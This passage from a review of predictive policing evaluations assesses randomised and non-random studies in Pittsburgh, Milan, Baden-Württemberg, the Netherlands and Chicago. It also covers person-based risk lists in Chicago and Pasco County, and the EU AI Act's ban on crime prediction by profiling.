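Compared with periods without a visit, Carter and colleagues' model implies about 27% more arrests of white residents and 51% more of Black residents in harm cells. They conclude that the increase was smaller for Black residents, based on ratios of 2.2 for white residents and 1.46 for Black residents. But those ratios compare harm patrols with crime patrols, and arrests of white residents were unusually low during crime patrols. The researchers warn that some of the visits may have followed an arrest rather than led to one.

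Mohler was on PredPol's board of directors. CEBCP classes the trial as "Very Rigorous" with "Mixed effects". "Mixed" is fair, but the rigour rating is based on the random assignment of beats, which the main regression only partly uses.

### Why Pittsburgh's result looks firmer than Philadelphia's

The Philadelphia and Pittsburgh estimates are closer than their p-values make them look. If the marked-car areas in Philadelphia had 47 property crimes against 68, comparing the two counts directly would give a p-value of about 0.05, close to Pittsburgh's 0.06. Ratcliffe and colleagues could not use that comparison because their districts differed so much. In Pittsburgh, the weekly switching removed most of those differences, so the direct comparison is reasonable and the Pittsburgh result deserves more weight.

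The Pittsburgh trial recorded 95 serious violent crimes in its comparison cells, while Philadelphia's violence phase recorded 24 in its control areas. With so few crimes in Philadelphia, the 24% rise in violence in the city's marked-car districts does not really contradict the Pittsburgh result.

Both reductions are larger than the 10 to 16% that Braga and Weisburd found for hot spots policing in general. Small trials that find a noticeable effect tend to overestimate it, so the true effects are probably smaller.

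Taylor and Ratcliffe's alternative designs didn't include switching each district weekly between a marked car and ordinary policing. By a rough calculation, this would have improved the trial's chance of detecting an effect more than any change they tried that kept the small patrol areas. If all 20 Philadelphia districts had alternated this way for the same 90 days, the patrol areas would have had about 136 property crimes in the comparison weeks. The trial would then have had nearly an 80% chance of detecting a 31% cut, but still less than a 30% chance of detecting a 16% cut. The calculation assumes that one week's patrols don't affect the next week, and that every district could start and stop the marked-car patrols on schedule.

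## Evaluations without random assignment

Most police forces that tried forecasting software did not randomise its use. Evaluators later compared recorded crime with levels from the year before or in places that didn't have the software.

A before-and-after comparison can establish that crime changed, but seldom why. A better version subtracts the change in a comparison place, which researchers call *difference-in-differences*:

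$$\text{effect} = (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}})$$

Without random assignment, researchers can compare the change in crime in a place that has the software with the change in a place that doesn't. This gives the right estimate of the software's effect only if crime in both places would have changed by the same amount without it. Nobody can check this directly, although similar trends in earlier years make it more believable.

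In a *natural experiment*, something outside the researcher's control and unrelated to crime, such as a shift rota, determines who gets the software. If the rota really is unrelated to crime, the comparison is nearly as good as a randomised one. Jabri's study of arrests and crime around PredPol's boxes in Los Angeles is a natural experiment, as is the best evaluation of a European program, from Milan.

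### Why crime often falls after police buy software

Police tend to buy burglary software when burglary is high. Germany recorded 167,136 home burglaries in 2015, the highest number for many years, and several German states began testing forecasts at about that time. By 2017 the number had fallen 30%, to 116,540. All 16 states recorded a fall that year, and burglary also declined in much of the rest of Europe. A force that bought software in 2015 could therefore have reported a similar fall even if the software had no effect.

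Even without a general trend, crime tends to return to normal after a peak, which is called *regression to the mean*. Suppose that a city has 12 districts, each with an average of 100 burglaries a year, and that only chance moves the numbers up or down. The worst district in any year will typically have about 116. If the police install the software there, they should expect about 100 burglaries the next year even if it prevents none. That fall of 14% is about as large as the average effect of hot spots policing.

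New software also often arrives with other changes, such as a new commander, overtime money, more cameras or a publicity campaign about window locks. A comparison area helps isolate the software's effect only if it had the same other changes.

Finally, many evaluators have an interest in the result. A vendor wants sales, and a police chief who has spent public money wants to show that it was well spent. Either can usually find a fall in crime somewhere, without falsifying anything, by choosing the type of crime, the months and the comparison area after seeing the figures.

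### Milan's two police forces

KeyCrime is a program that Milan police officer Mario Venturi developed to catch people who rob businesses. The Polizia, Italy's civilian national police, began using it in Milan in January 2008. *Crime is Terribly Revealing* (Mastrobuoni, 2019) evaluates the program using 2,167 robberies from January 2008 to June 2011.

The day after a robbery, a member of a four-person team telephones the victim and records what the robbers looked like, what they wore, and which weapons and vehicle they used. The team adds security camera pictures, which exist for about 80% of businesses. The KeyCrime program then helps the team compare the robbery with earlier ones and link those that share at least one robber or vehicle. For each series, the program forecasts what kind of business the group will rob next, and the neighbourhood, day and time. Patrols receive a short report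 with a description of the robbers, a map and photographs.

KeyCrime tracks groups of robbers who have already committed a robbery and whose names are often unknown. It differs from an ordinary place-based forecast, and unlike a person-based list, it does not rank people by their risk of future crime.

Robbers tended to repeat their earlier choices. On average, a group's next robbery was of its most frequent type of target 70% of the time, in its usual neighbourhood (a square three kilometres wide) 34% of the time, and during its usual police shift 50% of the time. If these choices are independent, a patrol that acts on all three will be correct on all three about 12% of the time. Even then, it has to guess which business of that type in the square the group will rob. But the forecasts don't have to reach far ahead, because about 60% of repeat robbers struck again within a week.

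Milan has a second police force, the Carabinieri, that does the same job as the Polizia. The Carabinieri are a military force, but their patrols in the city use the same model of gun and car and can read the same crime reports. The city has three sectors. At any moment the Polizia patrol two and the Carabinieri one, and the forces rotate roughly every six hours. The same shop might be in the Polizia's area at 3 p.m. on Tuesday and in the Carabinieri's at 3 p.m. on Wednesday. Mastrobuoni looked for signs that robbers timed their crimes to avoid the Polizia, the force with the software, and found none.

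Until 2010 only the Polizia had KeyCrime's forecasts. The table shows how many robberies each force solved in 2008 and 2009, calculated from the published percentages. A robbery counts as solved if police made an arrest before the same group committed another robbery.

| Robbery in the series | Carabinieri | Polizia |
|---|---|---|
| First | 21 of 161 (13.0%) | 62 of 420 (14.8%) |
| Second | 1 of 34 (2.9%) | 12 of 105 (11.4%) |
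| Third | 2 of 23 (8.7%) | 17 of 76 (22.4%) |
| Fourth or later | 6 of 104 (5.8%) | 48 of 332 (14.5%) |

When a group robs a business for the first time, KeyCrime has no earlier robberies by that group to work from. The first row therefore shows any general difference between the two forces, which is small. Across all later robberies, the Polizia solved 15.0% and the Carabinieri 5.6%. Subtracting the gap for first robberies leaves a difference of nearly 8 percentage points, and Mastrobuoni's regression gives 7.8.

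The Polizia did no better with repeat robbers than with new ones. The Carabinieri did much worse with repeat robbers, perhaps because the clumsiest robbers are caught early and the rest learn from experience.

### Two further tests, and nine solved robberies

The Polizia may always have been better at catching serial robbers. Mastrobuoni has no figures by force from before 2008, so he couldn't rule this out by looking at earlier years and used two other comparisons instead.

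The first comparison relies on the delay before the telephone interview. Because of this delay, patrols have no updated forecast for the second robbery when a group robs two shops on the same day. The Polizia solved fewer than 5% of these same-day robberies, but more than 15% of those that came a day after the previous one. The Carabinieri's rate did not change in the same way, and the difference-in-differences is 13.3 percentage points. This pattern is also evidence that the benefit came from patrols being in the right place and not from better detective work afterwards, since detectives could have used the new information whenever the robbery happened.

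The second uses prosecutors' decision to make the Polizia share their reports with the Carabinieri from January 2010. The gap between the forces in repeat robberies then shrank from about 9 points to under 2.

Each of these estimates is imprecise. The main one, 7.8 points, has a standard error of 4.0 and a p-value of about 0.05, and the other two have p-values of about 0.04. The comparison group is also small. The Carabinieri solved only nine of 161 repeat robberies in two years, and solving another eight would have halved the gap. The three tests are not independent because they share many of the same robberies.

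The Polizia used KeyCrime to decide which robberies belonged together. If an arrest helped the team recognise a robber's earlier crimes, solved robberies would be more likely to count as repeats, and the software would look more effective than it was. Mastrobuoni reports that the team linked robberies whether or not anyone had been arrested. The same-day test is less exposed to this problem because it uses only robberies already in a series.

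Even so, it is difficult to find another explanation for why the Polizia's advantage was missing for first robberies and same-day robberies, and why it shrank once the other force had the reports. The result is stronger evidence of an effect than most of the randomised trials have produced for place-based software, though the effect is on arrests.

### Catching robbers instead of deterring them

KeyCrime's forecasts prevent crime by putting repeat robbers in prison. The Polizia sometimes placed plain-clothes officers outside the shop they expected a group to rob, and visible officers outside the alternatives, to steer the robbers towards the trap. The plan relied on displacement, which counts as a failure in a patrol programme. Mastrobuoni draws the same contrast with other predictive software in the Bangkok Post's *Algorithms are our next weapon in fighting crime*. His evaluation does not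 settle whether Milan's robbers were also deterred.

To estimate how many robberies the arrests prevented, Mastrobuoni assumed that a group keeps robbing until police catch it. If police solve a share $c$ of its robberies, the group commits about $1/c$ in total. At the Carabinieri's rate of 5.6%, that is 17.8 robberies. If the software raises the rate by 10 percentage points, it is 6.4. About 85 new groups a year go on to rob again, so 11 fewer robberies per group means about 935 fewer a year. At an average of €2,800 per robbery, this saves roughly €2.5 million a year, while the four officers who run the system cost less than €100,000 a year.

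This estimate is probably too high. Milan recorded about 620 business robberies a year in this period, so the estimate implies there would have been about 1,550 without KeyCrime. Some groups would surely have stopped, moved away or quarrelled before their eighteenth robbery. The estimate also applies the Polizia's higher rate to the whole city, although the Carabinieri patrolled a third of it in 2008 and 2009. But the programme was so cheap that it would pay for itself even if the true number were a tenth of the estimate.

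Mastrobuoni also looked at whether robberies fell. In monthly figures from the Italian Banking Association, which had no part in the project, Milan's bank robberies rose until about the beginning of 2008 and then dropped from about 1.4 to 0.5 per 100,000 residents by 2011. Thefts and violent crimes in the province did not reverse in this way. The timing is consistent with an effect of predictive policing, but also with regression to the mean after a peak, as Mastrobuoni acknowledges. No weighted average of other Italian cities could reproduce Milan's steep rise before 2008, so he extended the city's own trend into later years. Against that projection, the fall is about 1.5 per 100,000, more than the actual rate when the decline began. This estimate assumes that the rise would otherwise have continued, which is hard to know.

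KeyCrime suits business robberies because they have features that bicycle thefts lack. Milan had fewer than two business robberies a day, so a small team could study each one. Almost every victim reported the crime, and serial offenders committed most of the robberies, often on camera.

### Burglary alerts in Baden-Württemberg

German police have mostly used forecasts against home burglary. In Baden-Württemberg, the police in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe tested PRECOBS, a German product that forecasts near repeats. When a burglary is reported, the software checks the report for signs of a professional burglar, such as the method of entry and the type of goods taken. If the signs match and the address is in an area with a history of near repeats, the software proposes an alert. If a police operator accepts it, officers patrol the area within 500 metres of the address for seven days.

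The first pilot ran for six months from the end of October 2015, and the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg evaluated it without a control group. Burglary fell in Stuttgart, but it had also fallen the winter before. It rose by 58% in the city of Karlsruhe.

More encouragingly, near repeats became less common in the areas the software covered, even in Karlsruhe. However, PRECOBS had selected those areas because they had many near repeats in the past. If some of those were due to chance, the number would have fallen towards the average anyway. In Stuttgart, alerts that got more patrol had fewer follow-up burglaries, but commanders had decided how much patrol to send, so the comparison is only suggestive.

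### Seventy-six silent alerts

For the second pilot, in 2017 and 2018, the evaluators persuaded the police to randomise. Gerstner and Dohse (2023), in *Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl*, describe it as the first true experiment in an evaluation of police measures in Germany. Whenever an operator accepted an alert, a web page randomly assigned it to be sent to local officers or withheld. During the winter, 95 alerts were sent and 76 were withheld. Operators could override the assignment if they saw an unusual cluster, and did so five times.

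Officers responded to the alerts they received, and police cars spent roughly 100 to 125% more time than usual in the circles. Police presence also rose by roughly 30 to 75% around burglaries that produced no active alert, because police normally pay attention to a street after a break-in. The experiment therefore compared a larger increase in patrol with a smaller one.

| Follow-up burglaries within 500 m and 7 days | Silent alerts | Relayed alerts |
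|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 76 | 95 |
| Alerts with no follow-up | 60 (79%) | 71 (75%) |
| Total follow-up burglaries | 30 | 34 |
| Follow-ups per alert | 0.39 | 0.36 |

The two groups hardly differ. Wheeler's formula for comparing counts gives a range from 45% fewer follow-up burglaries for the relayed alerts to about 50% more. The true range is probably wider, because burglaries cluster in time.

Gerstner and Dohse estimate in their summary that relaying an alert prevented about 0.29 burglaries. The estimate comes from a regression that controls for the increase in police presence, the distance to the nearest main road junction, the distance to the software's near-repeat area and the type of alert. Without these controls, the effect was not significant (p = 0.31). It became significant only when they added the distance to the junction, and they write that the mechanism behind this is hard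 to grasp.

There are two reasons to doubt the estimate that each alert prevented 0.29 burglaries. Police presence is a result of the alert and the main way an alert could prevent a burglary, so controlling for it removes much of the effect that the experiment was meant to measure and can distort what remains. The estimate also looks too large. If each of the 95 relayed alerts had prevented 0.29 burglaries, there would have been about 62 follow-up burglaries without them, or 0.65 per alert. The silent alerts had 0.39 per alert, and random assignment should have made the two groups similar.

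The results differed by type of alert, though the evidence is very thin. Among alerts that the software generated itself, 82% of the relayed ones had no follow-up burglary, compared with 67% of the silent ones. Among alerts that operators added for addresses close to the software's areas, the figures were 73% for relayed alerts and 84% for silent ones. Neither difference is significant. There were only 40 automatic alerts, because burglary had fallen so far that the software seldom had anything to respond to.

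Gerstner and Dohse call the effects very moderate. They also question whether the effort made sense in Stuttgart, where officers spent an average of 79 hours on each alert, compared with 31 in Karlsruhe. Even if an alert did prevent 0.29 burglaries, Stuttgart's police would have spent about 270 hours for each burglary prevented. That is close to the 320 officer-hours per violent crime prevented in Pittsburgh, although burglary is a much less serious crime.

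### North Rhine-Westphalia and the Netherlands

The police in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia built their own system, SKALA, which forecasts burglary risk by residential neighbourhood. Landeskriminalamt NRW's *Kooperative Evaluation des Projekts SKALA* (2018) covers almost three years. Duisburg and Cologne took part from May 2015, and Düsseldorf, Essen, Gelsenkirchen and finally Bonn joined in a second phase that ended in January 2018. The state's criminal police office ran the project and evaluated it with an independent research institute in Bremen.

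After reading the existing studies, the evaluators did not expect to find a statistically meaningful effect on burglary, partly because the later cities had so little time. They therefore asked more broadly whether SKALA benefited the police, and concentrated on how it worked inside the organisation. They still compared the pilot cities with others, counted arrests at the scene, and included a phase with a control group. According to Gerstner and Dohse, that phase assigned areas at random but had too few cases to produce a useful result.

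Saying in advance that the data couldn't answer the question was sensible, but it also made the evaluation hard to fail, because "added value" can mean better maps, quicker reports or closer cooperation between departments. A force can achieve all of these while burglary stays the same.

The Dutch police tested their own Crime Anticipation System in four local teams before deciding on a national roll-out. The system divides the map into 125-metre squares and scores each for the risk of burglary and other crimes. *Predictive policing* (Mali, Bronkhorst-Giesen and den Hengst, 2017) compared each team's average monthly burglaries with the national trend.

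| Area | Change in burglaries |
|---|---|
| Enschede | −8.9% |
| Groningen-Noord | −7.8% |
| Hoorn | −5.2% |
| Hoefkade (The Hague) | +8.6% |
| The Netherlands | −13.9% |

Burglary fell in three of the four pilot areas, but it fell faster in the country as a whole. Burglary was 6% higher in Enschede and 26% higher in Hoefkade than expected from the national trend. Mali and colleagues found no sign of the hoped-for effect in the figures. They had not claimed that they could prove an effect, because too many other things influence burglary.

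The figures don't show that the system made matters worse either, because each team covers a small area where burglary varies a lot by chance, and a national average is a crude comparison for a neighbourhood in The Hague. The amount of effort teams put in doesn't seem to have mattered much. Groningen-Noord set aside whole shifts for the forecasts and Enschede assigned nobody to them, yet their burglary figures changed by almost the same amount.

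Mali and colleagues worked at the Dutch police academy, and their client came from the Amsterdam police, which had built the system. They had little to gain from finding no effect, which makes their null result easier to believe.

### Risk terrain modelling in American cities

The developers of risk terrain modelling have also tested it in the field. Kennedy, Caplan and Piza (2018), in *A Multi-Jurisdictional Test of Risk Terrain Modeling*, released data from patrol programmes in six US states between 2012 and 2014. For each place where police acted on the risk map, the researchers looked for a similar comparison area where police did not.

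Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can measure, such as earlier crime or the number of bars. Unknown differences are a particular problem with risk maps. Police pick the places with the highest scores, so they must have had some reason for passing over a comparison place with an equally high score. Crime there may already have been falling, or the local commander may have had other plans. Random assignment would have removed this problem, as it did in Pittsburgh.

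Risk terrain modelling also changes what officers do. A map that identifies vacant buildings or petrol stations as the source of the risk encourages officers to inspect the buildings and talk to the station owners. Braga and colleagues found that such tactics tend to reduce crime more than extra patrol does. If crime falls after such a programme, the visits may be the reason, and an analyst with a list of last year's robberies could have suggested many of the same addresses. The comparison areas also lacked the partnership between researchers and police, which Piza, Kennedy and Caplan treat as a subject in itself in *Facilitators and Impediments to Designing, Implementing, and Evaluating Risk-Based Policing Strategies*.

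Kansas City, Missouri, shows how a programme's starting date can affect its results. In its account of risk-based policing, the Kansas City Police Department (2021) reports that violence in the city had risen steadily up to 2018, and that the chief looked for something new because hot spots policing and other measures had shown limited promise. A department in that situation would probably see some improvement with any new strategy. The account comes from the department that ran the programme and the Rutgers centre that developed the method.

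### Chicago's support centres

In January 2017, Chicago began opening Strategic Decision Support Centers, rooms in its police districts where officers and analysts monitor surveillance cameras, alerts from gunshot sensors, and forecasts of the places and people at highest risk. Staff use this information to plan the day's patrols and direct officers as crimes happen, and officers can also see it on their phones. The forecasts of people came from the city's controversial list of residents at risk of gun violence.

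RAND evaluated the centres about two years later. *Real-Time Crime Centers in Chicago*, by Hollywood, McKay and colleagues, examined how the centres worked and what happened to crime. According to Route Fifty's *How tech helps Chicago keep a lid on crime* (2019), the estimated reductions across ten types of crime ranged from 4.1% for battery to 14.8% for robbery, with burglary at 12.9%. The RAND researchers attributed the reductions to faster decisions and better awareness of what was happening in each district.

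These numbers are plausible and close to what hot spots policing achieves, but they don't show whether the forecasts helped. A camera operator who sees a robbery can send the nearest car without a forecast, and a gunshot sensor detects shots that have already been fired. To find out what the forecasts added, Chicago would have needed some centres with the cameras and sensors but without the forecasting software. Arietti (2024), in *Do real-time crime centers improve case clearance?*, used a difference-in-differences design to study whether the same centres helped police solve cases. That study can't isolate the effect of the forecasts either, since detectives can use camera footage whatever the forecast was.

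The starting date is a problem here as well. Chicago opened the first centres after 2016, when murders in the city rose sharply, and started with very violent districts. Some decline in 2017 was likely even without the centres. Comparing these districts with others accounts for a city-wide fall, but not for the extra fall expected in the places that had just had the worst year.

The earliest results are in the University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Strategic Decision Support Centers*, which reports that districts with a centre saw 21% fewer shootings and 8% fewer violent felonies in their first three months, with no detectable change in arrests, traffic stops or use of force. Three months is a short time for counting shootings in a single district. The Crime Lab had also helped to create the centres, with the city, the police and Sean Malinowski, a former Los Angeles chief of detectives who co-authored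 the PredPol trial. RAND's later estimates, which cover more districts and more months, are mostly smaller.

### Success figures from police and vendors

Press coverage soon distorted RAND's results. Forensic Magazine's *Real-time Crime Centers Can Reduce Crime by 40 Percent* takes its headline from the best result in any district, although the article gives an average reduction of 5 to 15%. With many districts and ten types of crime, there were bound to be some large falls and some poor results.

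Police in Dubai have credited predictive technology with a 25% fall in crime. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show whether the technology caused the fall. Readers would need to know which types of crime were counted, and over what dates, to see whether the count began at a peak. They would also need to know how crime changed in similar places without the system. If it fell by 20% there over the same period, the relative reduction in Dubai would be only about 6%. Patrol records would help too, since a force that adds officers along with the software can't tell which reduced crime.

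PredPol's early reputation came from a citywide trial in Santa Cruz, California, that at first had no control group. Police there tried the method for six months in 2011, just after what Mastrobuoni describes as an unprecedented crime wave. Crime fell, and *Time* magazine named the method one of the year's 50 best inventions.

The claim for the Trafford burglary maps was better supported, because police could compare a 26% fall in the pilot ward with a 9% fall across the wider city. The relative reduction was about 19%, but it came from a single ward that was not chosen at random.

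VICE News' *The Milan police have a high-tech solution to catch robbers* reported that robberies in Milan had fallen by 51% since the police began using KeyCrime and that the share of solved cases had risen to 60%. In Mastrobuoni's data, the share was 14%. Both figures could be right, because Mastrobuoni counted a robbery as solved only if police made an arrest before the group's next one. Counting every robbery in a series as solved once police had caught one member of the group would give 1,221 out of 2,164, or 56%.

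## Lists of people predicted to be involved in violence

Chicago's support centres took their forecasts about people from the Strategic Subjects List, the best documented of these lists. Chicago's police and the Illinois Institute of Technology built it with federal money to find people likely to be involved in gun violence, as victims or offenders, so that police could step in before a shooting. The model changed a great deal between the 2013 pilot and the programme's end in 2019, but the published evaluations of its effects cover only the pilot.

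### From co-arrests to a risk score

The first model drew on research showing that people with ties to homicide victims are more likely to become victims themselves. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes the model's two inputs, both from arrest records. If police arrested Adam and Ben together and someone later killed Ben, Adam had a first-degree link to a homicide victim. If police had also arrested Carl with Adam, but never with Ben, Carl had a second-degree link. The model counted each person's links over the past five years, gave recent ones more weight, and estimated the person's risk of being murdered using a quadratic curve, so each extra link raised the estimate by more than the one before. For people with many links, the estimated risk was thousands of times higher than the general public's. The developers considered these figures unstable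 and capped the score at "500+".

The plan was to list the 20 highest scorers in each police district and everyone who scored 500 or more. A headquarters unit then revised the list using its own intelligence, and the 426 people it listed on 26 March 2013 were not the 426 with the highest scores.

By the fifth version, the model no longer counted co-arrests. It used a person's age at their latest arrest, how often they had been a victim of a shooting or serious assault, their arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, any gang affiliation, and whether their involvement in crime was rising. It forecast whether they would shoot someone or be shot in the next 18 months. Everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor offence, received a score. By July 2018 that was 399,412 people. People who had been shot but not arrested had no score, because the police had no identification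 number for victims.

### Contact without a plan

Headquarters left prevention to district commanders, who were supposed to plan a suitable response for each listed person and account for it at COMPSTAT, the regular meetings where police leaders question commanders about crime. Saunders and colleagues interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts and watched 48 COMPSTAT presentations. The list did not come up in 33 of them, and only nine included discussion or advice about it. Some of the advice was to look for ways to detain listed people for longer, since arrests for minor offences led to immediate release.

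Seven districts sent officers to contact people on the list, usually at home. Ten told officers to make contact if they came across someone on it, and the other five used both approaches. Nobody told officers what to say. Saunders and colleagues doubted whether this amounted to a prevention strategy.

### What happened to the 426

Homicides in Chicago were already falling before the city's list came out. Saunders and colleagues found that they fell by 3.9 a month after its release, compared with the long-term trend. But when they reran the test with false starting dates in each of the six months before the list existed, they found falls of 4.1 to 6.3 a month. The list was also too small to explain a fall of 3.9 a month, or about 47 a year, since only three of the 405 people killed in the year after its release were on it.

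The police would not randomise, so Saunders and colleagues compared listed people with 17,754 others who had at least one link to a homicide victim. Some of these others had scores as high as people on the list, because headquarters had not selected them or because districts with few high scorers had filled their quota with lower-scoring people. The evaluators estimated each person's chance of being listed from their age, arrests, police contacts and score, and gave more weight to comparison people who resembled those on the list. After weighting, the comparison group was equivalent to 273 people. It was similar to the listed group in most respects but had a lower average risk score (209 against 269), which the analysis adjusted for.

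| Outcome within a year | Listed people relative to comparison group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shot | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.75 |
| Murdered | 1.04 | 0.28 to 3.9 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.2 to 6.7 |
| Arrested for murder | 1.57 | 0.64 to 3.9 |

The intervals, calculated from the published standard errors, are wide enough to include both a large benefit and a large harm. The study found no sign that the list protected anyone, but it could easily have missed a 30% fall in the risk of being shot.

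The rise in arrests for shootings is the only statistically significant result, and it is based on small numbers: nine listed people were arrested, against five in the matched group. Its p-value is 0.01, but a simple correction for the five outcomes that Saunders and colleagues tested would raise it to about 0.07. The groups also differed in a way the researchers could not measure, because headquarters had used its own intelligence to choose among high scorers and may have listed the people it already suspected of shootings.

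### Why arrests can rise while shootings don't fall

The police department explained that when someone was shot, officers checked the list for possible suspects. Arrests made this way can solve a shooting but come too late to prevent it. They might prevent later shootings by taking gunmen off the street, but nine arrests in a year would make little difference in a city with more than 400 murders.

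People on the list were about 50% more likely than the comparison group to have a contact card, the form officers fill in after stopping or talking to someone. However, officers may simply have filled in more cards for people they knew were on the list. The extra recorded contact did not account for the extra arrests. This finding is consistent with detectives using the list as a source of names.

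Saunders and colleagues found little evidence that the list provoked violence, for instance by labelling people or making others think they were informers. Listed people were no more likely to be shot, and commanders, who were usually frank about the pilot's problems, did not mention a surge in violence. However, the dates of the shootings were too incomplete to settle the question.

*Patrolling the Future* (2020), an undergraduate thesis, compared people eligible for the pilot list with similar people who were not. Those eligible were 2.07 times as likely to be found not guilty of all charges. This difference came mainly from people with earlier drug arrests. One explanation is that police arrested people on the list on weaker evidence. Nobody seems to have replicated the estimate.

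### The inspector general's findings

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) examined the last version of the list and its successor, the Crime and Victimization Risk Model, which replaced scores with risk tiers in January 2019. The police received $3.8 million in federal grants for the programme. They did not update the scores between August 2016 and the launch of the new model, so a person's score stayed the same for nearly two and a half years, whatever they did.

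Every sworn officer could see the scores, but few had been trained in what they meant. One district commander guessed that 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, although the department's data identified 16.3% as gang members. From March 2015, officers put scores in arrest reports. Senior staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access, but the county sheriff had access under a signed agreement, and prosecutors and the mayor's office received some of the information.

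The scores counted arrests whether or not they led to a conviction. Police also used the scores to help decide who received a "custom notification", a visit meant to connect people at risk with social services. Under the department's rules, a person who had received one could face harsher charges if police arrested them again. An arrest without a conviction could therefore contribute, through the score, to harsher charges after a later arrest.

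Nobody evaluated versions two to five of the list. When RAND published its study of the first version, the department replied that it was already using the fifth. The developers reported that the model had improved, and that 29% of the top 400 people on a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. Even if the model did improve, better forecasts would not have given the department the plan it lacked for using them.

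The police shut down the risk models on 1 November 2019, a month after the grant ended and before the inspector general's report came out in January 2020. They had never obtained the model itself from the university, so they could not have run it on their own.

### Pasco County's prolific offenders

Officers in Chicago's pilot had a list but no instructions for using it. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, required its deputies from 2015 to keep visiting the people on its list, which was aimed mainly at property crime.

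*Targeted*, a 2020 Tampa Bay Times investigation, describes how the Pasco County Sheriff's Office in Florida chose people for its list. A computer gave people points for each arrest, even if prosecutors dropped the charges, and for being a suspect. Missed court dates also raised the score, as did appearing in five or more police reports, even as a witness or victim. Every three months, analysts reviewed the highest scorers and chose about 100 "prolific offenders". The newspaper obtained the names of 946 people the office had targeted and records of more than 12,500 checks on them, about 13 per person. At least 95 of them were under 18 when they were targeted.

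One person on the list was a 15-year-old whose only charges were for stealing motorised bicycles with a friend. Deputies went to his home at least 21 times in under five months, although he already had a probation officer. They also targeted relatives who lived at the same address as someone on the list. Deputies fined one teenager's mother $2,500 for keeping chickens, and arrested another teenager's father three times in a few months. Prosecutors dropped the charges from the first and third arrests, and the family moved to another county. A former corporal said that his team measured the grass of people who would not cooperate, looking for a reason to cite them.

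The newspaper checked these accounts against dispatch logs and body-camera footage, so they are more reliable than interviews alone. But some of the former deputies it quoted were suing the sheriff, and the 24 families it interviewed were not a random sample. Three parents had no complaints, and two of them were glad of the help.

Property crime fell in Pasco, and the sheriff's office credited the programme. But it fell by a similar amount in the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby, while violent crime rose only in Pasco. In a published response, the office argued that neighbouring forces used similar methods, so the regional fall counted in the programme's favour. To support that argument, the office would need evidence that its neighbours ran anything as intensive. Even then, there would be no comparison group for measuring the programme's effect.

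Four residents sued in March 2021. The judge threw out their claim of unequal treatment and found that the written policies were not unconstitutional on their face, but left for trial whether deputies had violated the residents' rights in practice. The sheriff's office told the court in 2023 that it was phasing out the list. Under the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), signed that December just before the trial, the residents received $105,000. The agreement states that checks at their homes, some at night, went beyond the permission anyone has to knock on a door, and interfered with family relationships and personal liberty. The sheriff also promised not to bring back the list or a similar programme of repeated visits without suspicion, and the court can enforce that promise.

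Wilson (2024), writing for the residents' lawyers in *Case Closed*, called this an admission that the programme violated the constitution. The agreement comes close to that, but it also records that the sheriff denies liability. Because the case never reached trial, no court ruled on whether the visits were unconstitutional, and the settlement does not bind police elsewhere.

### The case for lists, and whether anyone has tried services

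The strongest argument for these lists is that violence is concentrated among few people. In the year after Chicago's pilot began, people with at least one co-arrest link to a homicide victim made up well under 1% of the city but about 16% of those murdered. If the police know roughly who is in danger, doing nothing also causes harm. False alarms matter less when a police visit offers help than when it is a threat, because an offer of help does little harm to someone who was never going to be shot.

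But high relative risk can still mean low absolute risk. About 0.4% of the people with links died in that year, so a programme would have to reach about 280 of them to include one future victim. Reaching that many people is feasible with a cheap offer of help but hard to justify with 21 home visits.

The usual evidence for working with people at high risk comes from *focused deterrence*, in which police and community groups meet known offenders, offer them social services and warn them of closer enforcement if the violence continues. At the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024), Thomas Abt of the University of Maryland said that 19 of 24 non-randomised tests had found noteworthy reductions in crime. This supports prediction software only indirectly, because police and local partners chose the participants themselves. Most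 of the studies measured crime in the area and did not follow the people who received the offer. The programmes also combine help with threats, so the effect of help alone is unclear from these studies.

Neither Chicago nor Pasco properly tested offering services to the people on its police list. In one of Chicago's 22 districts, the commander or a deputy visited listed people with someone from a non-profit that arranged services. These visits reached under 5% of the people on the list, and nobody recorded whether anyone used the services. Pasco's deputies were supposed to hand out a card with the contact details of 20 local organisations.

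A separate Chicago programme tested services outside the police. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,456 men whom an algorithm, outreach workers or the prison and parole system had identified as being at high risk. The researchers randomly chose which men to offer an 18-month job with cognitive behavioural therapy. After 20 months, the offer had not significantly changed the main measure of serious violence. Arrests and injuries from shootings fell sharply among the men whom outreach workers had referred, but this is more encouraging for services than for choosing people by algorithm alone.

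### What the European Union has banned

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime *solely* by profiling them or assessing their personality. As in EU data protection law, profiling means the automated use of personal data to judge things about someone. The law firm Wiggin gives the example of police predicting crime only from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. According to DLA Piper (2025), the ban can also apply to private companies, for instance when they act for the police or screen customers for money laundering.

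The ban leaves a good deal lawful:

- Police can still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.
- Place-based forecasts remain legal, unless the system uses location to profile a person, for example by scoring people according to their address.
- Forecasts about companies and other organisations are generally outside the ban, as are forecasts of administrative offences, which are not crimes.

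The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out these limits but are not binding, so the courts will ultimately decide where the limits lie.

Whether the ban would cover Pasco's list probably depends on the word "solely". Analysts chose the final names by hand, so a police force might argue that the list fell outside the ban. But the analysts were choosing people for what they might do next, and the exception covers human judgements about a crime that has already left evidence. Chicago's first model predicted who would be murdered, while the ban covers only predictions that someone will commit an offence. A European force could therefore lawfully build a list of likely victims, but the Chicago pilot suggests that detectives might then use it to look for suspects.

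## What officers do with the forecasts

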